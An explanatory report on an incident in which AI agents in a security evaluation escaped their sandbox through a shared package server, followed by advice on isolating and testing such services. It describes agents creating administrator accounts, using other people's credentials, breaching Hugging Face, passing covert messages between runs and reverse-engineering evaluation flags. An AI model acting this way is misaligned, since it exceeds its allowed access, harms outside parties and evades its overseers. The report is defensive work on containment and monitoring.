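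The other reason is that OpenAI was not watching the most informative evidence, the agents' chains of thought. It already had software to monitor them, but used it mainly for internal coding work and less for research workloads. The agents wrote openly in their reasoning about the board and about getting online, while the network tools recorded only side effects, such as a scan.

OpenAI does not report any alert going off during the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

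The alert of 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure. It arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read the 956 secrets, gained control of a machine that hosted Artifactory, and created another administrator account.

On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion into its own systems. It also reported finding the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym completely and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

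### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to more of its research. It says its current system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This claim is retrospective, because OpenAI put the system in place after the incident, when it knew what the behaviour looked like. OpenAI does not report how often the system would have paged staff about harmless runs. A monitor that raises hundreds of false alarms a day could pass the same test and still fail in practice.

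The claim is also modest given the timeline. Agents reached the internet on 8 July at 00:06, and Hugging Face's server first disclosed its credentials on 11 July at 04:38, about 76 hours later. A page sent two days after the escape would still have come more than a day before that disclosure, early enough to prevent the breach if somebody had stopped the runs.

Staff would still have had to act on the page. On 27 June they received an alert, identified the evaluation, and understood that Artifactory was a route to other systems, but let the run continue. OpenAI now expects teams to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If staff follow it, this rule addresses that failure more directly than earlier detection does.

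### A badly built sandbox, or misbehaving models?

Critics blame OpenAI's engineering, saying that the sandbox was badly built and that the evaluation did not need a live proxy, a server that fetches things from the internet on request. OpenAI accepts that its security controls were insufficient, but also points to previously unknown flaws and to misaligned behaviour, in which models pursued their tasks by means OpenAI had not intended.

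Whether a live proxy was necessary matters for some of the failures and not for others.

| Failure | Could it have happened if Artifactory had not fetched from the internet? |
|---|---|
| Internet access through Artifactory | No |
| Trusted image replaced | Not in this way, because the substitute came from an outside account |
| Code run on the server on 13 July | Not in this way, because Artifactory fetched the malicious package |
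| Administrator rights on 26 June | Yes |
| Leftover files readable by other runs | Yes |

An offline collection of packages would therefore have closed the route that led to Hugging Face. OpenAI says some research workloads needed package or browser access, but it does not say that ExploitGym needed packages that could not have been prepared in advance. Since the incident, OpenAI has barred high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another service, conceding much of the critics' point.

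Several other facts support the critics. Many workloads shared one credential, and anonymous users could read parts of the cache. On 19 July, agents escaped from an Artifactory container through a Linux kernel flaw that was already public, so a software update could have fixed at least one of the weaknesses. Most importantly, OpenAI resumed the evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over Artifactory, and let agents use the same product again. The next flaw was new, but by then OpenAI could have expected agents to look for one.

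Some evidence supports OpenAI's account too. JFrog confirms that its product contained previously unknown flaws, which no customer could have patched beforehand. OpenAI's network controls stopped the agent that tried to connect directly on 9 July. JFrog also says that the full chain of events took 3 million GPU hours. That suggests an unusually large effort, although the figure does not separate out the time spent finding flaws.

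The strongest evidence that behaviour was a separate cause comes from agents that already had internet access through OpenAI's WebCache service. On 13 May, one of these agents used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing file. On 26 May, others found six such credentials, used them to create a repository, and set up their own web relay on Hugging Face's hosting service. None of this required a flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected with the July breach, but it shows that models would use other people's credentials when they got the chance. Better isolation would have reduced their opportunities to do this, but not their willingness.

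Staff did not need to know how or why the agents had got into Artifactory before stopping a run that was using it to reach other systems, so unknown flaws and misaligned models do not explain the decision of 27 June. OpenAI itself says that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

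## Designing and testing isolation for shared package services

Fixing the known flaws in Artifactory did not stop OpenAI's agents from exchanging messages through it. An operator who wants agents to install software without affecting each other has to change what the service lets them share, by removing storage that several runs can write to and see, credentials that cover more than one run, and the service's route to the internet. The operator also has to use more than one barrier.

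PEACH, a method Wiz developed from its research on cloud platforms, helps an operator find these weaknesses. According to Wiz's *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications*, a reviewer asks how complex an interface is, whether tenants share it or have their own copies, what kind of boundary separates them, and how strong that boundary is. The name stands for five measures of the boundary's strength: privilege, encryption, authentication, connectivity and hygiene. Hygiene means removing secrets, logs and software that an intruder could use.

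OpenAI's Artifactory server would have done badly in such a review because it supported more than 20 package formats, many workloads shared one credential, and anyone could read a signing key stored in the cache. Wiz suggests three kinds of remedy: limiting what users can do through the interface, strengthening or replacing the boundaries, and giving each tenant a separate copy of a shared component.

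### Shared writable state

SLSA, a community-developed standard for secure software builds, ranks build platforms from level 0, which requires nothing, to level 3. A level 3 platform must prevent builds from influencing one another, even within the same project. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), SLSA's post about the TanStack attack, explains that this means no build may insert false entries into a cache that another build uses. A build also may not obtain the platform's secrets or influence the environment of a later build.

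The TanStack attack broke all three rules. The malicious packages carried build records with valid signatures, but npm's built-in records meet only level 2, which does not require isolation between builds. Several reports nevertheless described the records as level 3.

SLSA's cache rule covers false entries. A cache could comply with the rule and still reveal to one build what another had fetched, so the rule protects against poisoning better than against fingerprinting or messages passed between builds.

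A fixed, read-only snapshot is the most thorough way to remove shared writable state. The operator chooses a set of packages, records their hashes, and serves the same set to every run until the next update. Runs can't store messages in it, replace files or leave keys behind. The operator also has to hide download counts and last-access times, since these would reveal what other runs had read.

Updating the snapshot can reopen the channel between runs. If the operator adds every package requested today to tomorrow's snapshot, a run can pass information to other runs through the packages it requests. The operator can avoid this by choosing additions from a public list of popular packages and giving any unusual package only to the run that requested it.

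When runs need to write to a repository, each can have its own. Cloudflare's *Best practices for Artifacts*, written for a service that hosts code repositories for agents, recommends one repository for each unit of autonomous work, even if 10,000 agents need 10,000 repositories. It warns against using one shared repository as a queue for many agents. Each new repository should start as a fork of a reviewed original, so every agent begins with the same files.

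Cloudflare's advice covers repositories that hold agents' work, not public packages, and is partly meant to prevent conflicts and accidental overwrites. But the same structure works for a package cache, where each run can start from a reviewed collection and store whatever it adds in a private area. An operator who uses forks for this should check whether they share stored data, as GitHub's do.

A single server can also keep tenants' copies apart by including the tenant in the cache key:

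k = H(t, r, p)

Here t identifies the tenant, r the repository and p the file's path, and H is a hash function. Two tenants who request the same file get different keys and separate copies. The server has to take t from the tenant's login, because a client that could choose t could send another tenant's. GitHub's build cache had a similar weakness, since it accepted whatever key a job sent.

The server also has to mark where each part of the key ends. If it only joined the names, tenant "run1" using repository "2lib" would get the same key as tenant "run12" using "lib". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list such collisions among the ways information leaks between contexts in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. Separate keys do not hide directory names, so the server must also limit listings to each tenant's own entries.

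According to Nx, a cached build result must also meet two conditions to be trustworthy. Its key must accurately describe it, and only trusted builds can be allowed to write under that key. SLSA's ideal key covers all of a build's inputs, including the dependencies of its dependencies. This helps with the first condition but not the second, because an attacker can still produce a malicious program from the correct inputs.

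Deleting a run's data afterwards protects later runs but not those that overlap with it. OpenAI replaced its Artifactory server with an empty one on 6 July, and agents had started a new message board by 8 July. An older version of SLSA required a new environment for every build, but that is not enough if the build can still read from an old cache. TanStack's release job ran on a fresh machine and still fetched poisoned files that way.

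Cleanup has to remove records of failed lookups and metadata as well as files, and reset any changed settings. Restoring the whole store from a clean copy is therefore safer than deleting items one by one. If a run has copied a secret into the cache, the operator also has to replace the secret, because it will still work after the cached copy is deleted.

### Shared authority

Kubernetes, which manages containers, recently changed how tenants share stored images. Each machine keeps the images it has downloaded so that later containers start faster. Under common settings, a tenant with no right to a private image could still start a container from it if another tenant had already downloaded it to the same machine.

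Kubernetes' *KEP-2535* (2021), the design for the fix, has each machine record which credentials have downloaded an image. A container with different credentials must pass a check before it can use the stored copy. Kubernetes (2025) announced the change's first release in version 1.33, four years after the proposal, and it reached beta in version 1.35.

Under this design, tenants still share the stored data, but each now needs its own authorization to use it. A package service could save storage the same way. A tenant with valid credentials might still infer from a fast start that another tenant had used the image.

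Three limits matter for agents:

- Containers with the same credential need no new check, so the change would not have separated OpenAI's workloads that shared one.
- A credential that has worked once remains good for the stored image, even after it expires.
- By default, images that reached the machine by another route are exempt. Administrators can restrict the exemption to a list or require a check for every image.

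Separate credentials for each run would make the first limit matter much less. Cloudflare recommends a fresh token for each agent session, valid for a single repository and read-only unless the agent needs to write. Its sample code issues a token that lasts 15 minutes.

Many runs last longer than that. On DeepSeek's platform, about half of the sampled containers lasted more than 17.4 minutes, so their tokens would need renewing. Renewal is also a risk, since a flaw in Artifactory's token renewal gave OpenAI's agents administrator rights in June. A trusted program outside the sandbox can hold and renew the token more safely. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, also describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws a permission as soon as the agent finishes the subtask that needed it.

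Per-run credentials achieve little if the server also accepts anonymous requests. An operator should turn off anonymous access and then confirm that requests without credentials fail, because at least one Artifactory flaw could give unauthenticated callers a token even when anonymous access was off.

### The route to the internet

Package managers have begun to separate downloading from installing. Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, is moving to a two-stage design in version 7.0.0, released on 13 September 2026. The fetch stage has network access and can write to caches, while the install stage runs offline and can only read them (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Sandboxing*). Code that runs during installation therefore can't download more software or change what later installations receive.

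Opam, the package manager for the programming language OCaml, adopted this approach before Homebrew. Since 2018, it has by default downloaded packages outside its sandbox and then built and installed them without network access. On Windows, it still runs without a sandbox.

For AI agents, the operator can give the fetch stage to a separate trusted job:

1. The run asks for a package by name and version. It cannot supply a web address.

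2. The trusted job checks the request against the operator's rules and downloads the package from a source that the operator has chosen.

3. The job checks the package's hash against an independent record, scans the file, and puts it in the run's read-only area.

4. The run installs the package offline.

Having runs request packages by name instead of by address removes the simplest form of server-side request forgery, because the run no longer chooses where the server connects. The fetch job still processes untrusted files, and Stepankin's research on package proxies showed that a file can be used to attack the server that unpacks it. The job should therefore run in its own sandbox, without credentials for anything else. Homebrew's developers have proposed extending their sandbox to cover the unpacking of downloaded archives and disk images.

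Nesbitt, who helps maintain Homebrew, quotes its release notes as saying that sandboxing "cannot make untrusted software safe to run". Nesbitt adds that somebody still has to check what the offline stage produces. A malicious library can install without using the network and do its damage when a program loads it later.

SLSA does not require this separation. A future level 4 might require each build to pin its exact dependencies and use only the inputs it declares, but a platform can meet level 3 and still fetch packages from the internet during a build.

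OpenAI bans internet access for high-risk workloads, though it says they may still use a cached internet service where a specific workflow needs it. Other research workloads can get live fetching through the same service, but only case by case.

The replacement cache is also shared. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads can still reach, but it does not describe how the new cache keeps runs apart. If runs can see traces of each other's requests in the new cache, they could build another message board without any route to the internet.

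A list of approved destinations is also only as safe as the sites on it. In May, OpenAI's agents set up a web relay on Hugging Face's hosting service, so approving that site would have let them reach many others. Lists of forbidden items are weaker still. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found that 69.0 to 98.6 per cent were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Those lists blocked commands, not web addresses, but both kinds of list require somebody to think of every dangerous item in advance, which is the weakness Hardy identified.

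### Barriers that fail separately

A second barrier adds the most protection when its software, credentials and administrators are different from the first's. Suppose two barriers each fail against 1 attack in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both fail against 1 attack in 10,000. But if 1 attack in 500 captures an administrator account that controls both, they both fail against about 1 attack in 476. That is roughly 21 times as often, even though each barrier is otherwise as strong as before.

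OpenAI's redesign follows this reasoning. It requires high-risk model code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster. Further controls are meant to prevent a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI described much of this as work in progress in August, and it has not published the cost or the results of any test of the finished design.

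*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Imperial College London and Microsoft, proposes a stronger separation. Each agent gets its own virtual machine, paired with a second one that supervises it. The processor's hardware protects the two machines from each other and from the host computer. The agent's machine has only two connections for files and network traffic, and both lead to the supervisor.

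When the agent opens a network connection, the supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the operator's policy. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor makes it on the agent's behalf. The agent holds only fake credentials, which the supervisor replaces with real ones in approved requests. Even an agent that takes complete control of its own machine can't read the real credentials there or change the policy. However, a website might send a credential back in its reply, and OpenAI reports that its agents captured credentials this way.

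Airlock also records the agent's file and network activity in an external append-only ledger. A new encrypted web connection must wait until the ledger has stored a record of it.

Abdollahi and colleagues measured the cost on 12 agent tasks, with six runs of each:

| Average per task | Ordinary sandbox | Airlock | Airlock with ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 95.0 s |
| Local processing | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | not reported |

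Airlock increased total time by 7 per cent, and the ledger added another 4 per cent. The increase is small mainly because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. Local processing alone took 33 per cent longer. Throughput between the agent and its supervisor fell by 51 to 70 per cent, which would matter for large package downloads. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14 per cent, but small writes that had to go straight to disk took 2.5 times as long.

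The total times are noisy. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4 per cent faster with Airlock, mainly because the agents happened to take fewer steps. No commercial processor with the necessary hardware was available, so the researchers used a cheap development board that imitates that hardware in software. They expect the real hardware to be faster.

Airlock could use a lot of memory at the scale of agent training. In the experiment, the supervisor had 1 gigabyte. At DeepSeek's peak of about 2,400 sandboxes per machine, giving each sandbox its own supervisor of that size would take about 2.4 terabytes per machine. The researchers do not claim that 1 gigabyte is the minimum. An operator could also reserve Airlock for the most dangerous runs.

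Airlock would not make a shared package service safe by itself, because its guarantees do not cover misuse of services that the policy allows. A download-only policy could block explicit requests to create a directory, but on a cache that fills on demand, an ordinary download also creates an entry that others may see. Abdollahi and colleagues also do not close channels based on timing or competition for the processor.

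### The case for sharing, and the price of separation

Sharing a cache saves the most downloading when many runs need the same software. If a job starts 32,000 sandboxes, the most that a single DeepSeek job can request, and each needs the same 50-megabyte library, a shared cache downloads the library from the public registry once. With a separate cache for each sandbox, the job downloads 1.6 terabytes, which would take about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

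Besides being faster, a single service gives the operator one place to scan packages, install security fixes and look for suspicious requests. It also makes it easier to give every run the same version of a library, so that software differences don't affect their scores. If each run has its own server instead, the operator has to install every security fix on all of them.

These are good reasons to share approved packages, but they don't require shared write access. A read-only snapshot provides nearly all of the savings, and a small private area for each run can hold any other packages it needs. Suppose each of the 32,000 runs installs 200 packages and the snapshot contains 99 per cent of them. The trusted job then handles 64,000 requests instead of 6.4 million. These figures are hypothetical, but they show how much the number of requests depends on which packages the snapshot contains.

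A snapshot lacks security fixes released since its last update, and if a package is missing, an agent may fail a task it could otherwise have solved. But an old snapshot is useful for some tests. If it predates the developers' solution, an agent can't find the answer by installing a newer release.

Several other controls have published costs:

| Control | Cost or speed | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
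| Checking a tenant's right to a stored image | A request of a few kilobytes | The container can't start if the check is required and the registry is down |
| Saving and restoring an agent's state (DeltaBox) | Single-digit milliseconds | Covers the sandbox, not the package server |
| Isolating the parts of an agent system (IsolateGPT) | Under 30 per cent on most queries tested | Isolates applications, not runs |
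| Airlock with its ledger | About 11 per cent more time per task | Prototype hardware |

The image check adds little overhead because a machine that contacts the registry downloads only the parts of the image it lacks, according to Kubernetes. The figures for DeltaBox and IsolateGPT come from Rashidi's survey, which also found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs and permission systems on the same test. The overheads in the table come from different tasks and machines, so readers can't use them to tell which control offers the most protection for its overhead.

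These figures leave out the work of reaching SLSA's level 3, which SLSA warns usually requires significant changes to an existing build platform. On GitHub, developers can reach level 3 by using a shared workflow that someone else maintains, but they then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

### Controls against the documented failures

The table below rates each control as if the operator had used it alone. "Stopped" applies only to the route the attacker or agent used. The ratings are judgements based on the published accounts, because nobody has repeated these incidents with the controls in place.

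| Failure | Read-only snapshot | Separate store per run | Per-run credentials, no anonymous access | No live fetching for untrusted runs | Virtual machines and independent network controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message boards in Artifactory | Stopped | Stopped | Narrowed | Left open | Left open |
| Signing key left for a later run | Stopped | Stopped | Narrowed | Left open | Left open |
| Internet access through Artifactory | Narrowed | Left open | Left open | Stopped | Narrowed |
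| Trusted container image replaced | Stopped | Narrowed | Left open | Stopped | Narrowed |
| Administrator rights on 26 June | Left open | Left open | Narrowed | Left open | Narrowed |
| Newer package releases at DeepSeek | Stopped | Left open | Left open | Narrowed | Left open |
| Poisoned build cache at TanStack | Stopped | Stopped | Narrowed | Left open | Left open |
| Shared image registry at Hugging Face | Unsuitable | Stopped | Stopped | Left open | Left open |
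| SAP's internal services | Left open | Left open | Narrowed | Left open | Narrowed |

No single control stops every failure in this list. A read-only snapshot stops the most, but it doesn't fix flaws in the server's login system, and it doesn't suit a service such as Hugging Face Spaces, where customers have to store the images they build. Preventing live fetching closes the main route that led to the Hugging Face attack but doesn't stop messages between runs.

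Some ratings depend on how the control is set up. A separate store would only have narrowed the attack on the trusted image. The agent was trying to change the container it had to break into, and if that container had used the same private store as the agent, the substitution could still have worked. For DeepSeek, the snapshot has to predate the solution. The ratings for network controls assume that the controls also restrict the package service, because OpenAI's existing controls blocked a direct connection on 9 July but let the agent go through Artifactory.

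Per-run credentials have few "stopped" ratings, but they make every other control easier to enforce. Without them, the server can't match each store to its run, and the operator can't cut off one run without affecting others.

### A two-run test

An operator can check for leaks by comparing what one tenant sees when another tenant is active with what it sees when the other is absent. This is a practical test of noninterference.

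1. Save the complete state of the package service, including its files, database and settings.

2. Run a fixed script as tenant B while A is absent. Record every answer that B receives and how long it takes.

3. Restore the saved state and start tenant A. A should install packages, ask for missing ones, try to create and change entries, and put load on the server.

4. Run B's script again without changing it, both while A is active and after A has finished. Compare the two records.

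5. Repeat the test with the tenants' roles reversed, since B may be able to affect A even if A can't affect B.

B's script has to use every function that a real agent could use, not only the package installer. Each action looks for a different leak:

| What B does | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|
| Lists directories and descriptive fields | B can see A's requests or messages |
| Installs a package missing from the saved state | A's download changed what B can get |
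| Asks for a name after A's request for it failed | The server applies A's failed lookup to B |
| Compares files with hashes kept elsewhere | A changed what B receives |
| Times each answer | B can detect A's load or stored copies |
| Uses up its storage allowance | A can affect how much space B has |

Some details of what workload B sees, such as the time of day and request numbers, will differ between runs even without a leak. The operator can identify these details by running B's script twice with workload A absent. The operator should then give A and B fixed scripts and choose at random whether A is active in each trial, so that a busy period on the network isn't mistaken for a leak.

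B should also repeat its checks after a run ends, after cleanup, and after the server refreshes its package lists, because some leaks are visible only at certain times. Artifactory caches a failed lookup for 30 minutes by default, so a test that waited an hour would miss that channel. Nightly cleanup could reveal A's activity a day later.

Any unexplained difference in stored information is a failure. Response times need a statistical test because they vary even when A is inactive. One method is to have a program predict from B's timings whether A was active. In 100 trials with A active half the time on average, a program with no useful information will be right about 50 times, and has less than a 5 per cent chance of being right 59 times or more.

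Even a weak signal can matter. Suppose the program is right 59 per cent of the time in the long run, whether A is active or not. If q is its accuracy, each trial reveals at least

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) ≈ 0.023 bits.

Two cooperating runs with an efficient error-correcting code could use this timing signal to send a 128-bit key in about 5,400 trials, or an hour and a half at one trial per second. A test with 100 trials would miss a signal of this strength almost half the time, so timing tests need hundreds of trials or more.

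OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory server would probably have failed the simplest part of this test. Agents could see traces of other users' installations, so B's directory listing would likely have changed when A installed a new package. OpenAI does not report checking for such changes before it resumed its security evaluations on 7 July, the day after the rebuilt server came online.

### Planted markers and repeated checks

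The two-run test uses scripts, but real agents may do things the script's author did not consider. An operator can also look for leaks during real runs by planting markers. A marker is a unique random string that should never leave one run's area. If a marker from run A appears in run B's files, messages or answers, information has crossed the boundary.

Putting a different marker in each place that might leak, such as a file, a package name and a descriptive field, helps to identify the route. If only the marker in the package name reaches another run, the leak involves names or listings.

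Markers can also protect test scores. If each run has a different random answer to the same task, a run that submits another run's answer must have obtained it from outside its own run. The answers should not follow a rule that an agent can discover, as OpenAI's agents did when they worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags. This check detects copied answers but not copied methods, which an agent can apply to its own version of the task.

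An operator can plant a credential that grants no access and triggers an alert if anyone tries to use it. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its monitoring, though it doesn't say what they consist of. It is also adding automated probers that regularly test whether its controls work.

A safe configuration may not stay safe. OpenAI warns that gaps can come from human error or from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. An operator should therefore repeat the two-run test after a software update, a change to permissions or network rules, or the addition of a package format, and before restarting work after an incident.

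A test can find mistakes that a review of the written policy would miss. Rashidi notes that the enforcement systems in the survey are designed for an honest policy author and do not handle errors in writing the policy. If a rule accidentally gives every run access to one directory, the software can enforce it perfectly and still not isolate the runs.

### Turning an alert into a stop

OpenAI's staff let the run continue after the 27 June alert, so an operator also needs rules for which alerts require stopping a run.

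OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and teams then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm or pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software to end an evaluation when nobody answers the page, and on tools to stop all runs of a certain task or type of agent at once. Under its new protocol, unauthorised coordination between runs will be a reason to escalate.

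Under these limits, an hour could pass between the first finding and the stop. In June, agents created two administrator accounts within 22 minutes of exploiting the flaw that gave them an administrator's token. In July, Hugging Face's stolen credentials were on the message board within half an hour.

An automatic stop is justified when a run produces a signal that a harmless run almost never should, such as when a workload uses a planted credential, another run's marker appears, or a workload creates a new administrator account. Less certain signals, such as unusual package names or heavy traffic, can go to a person first. Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt a harmless run, but the operator can restart that run and can't withdraw a message that other agents have already read.

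The operator has to stop every run that could have used the same store, because those runs may already have the leaked information. The operator should also cut the package service's own network access, revoke the credentials involved, and preserve the store for investigators. Before the runs restart, someone other than the evaluation's owner should confirm that the cause is gone and the two-run test passes.

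These measures work only if the service records who wrote what. According to trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, GitHub's audit log did not record the cache write in the TanStack attack, and a poisoned entry looked like a legitimate one in the listing. For each write, a package service should therefore record the run, the item, its hash and the time in a log that runs can't read or change.

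Other evidence may exist even when the cache has no useful log. SLSA notes that both TanStack workflow runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. An alert for any package published during a failed run would have exposed the attack within minutes.

### What a passed test cannot prove

A passed test covers only the actions in its scripts. A script that checked file contents but not directory names would have missed OpenAI's July message board. The test also covers only the server's normal behavior. Agents that find a new flaw can make the server do things that ordinary requests would not reveal, as they did when they ran their own code on Artifactory on 13 July.

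A long test can miss rare leaks. If 300 independent trials show no leak, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 such trials would show one. On a platform with 3 million sandboxes a day, such as DeepSeek's, a leak at that rate could affect 30,000 of them.

The comparison also misses a problem that affects both tenants equally. If the approved snapshot contains a malicious library, B receives the same library whether or not A is active, so the test passes. Only checks on the packages themselves can find the malicious library.

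The test also doesn't cover people and services that nobody included as tenants. A run may reveal its package requests to a public registry even if no other run can see them. Two runs that can't communicate through the package cache may still communicate through a website that both can reach, or through a test-data server that the operator forgot to test.
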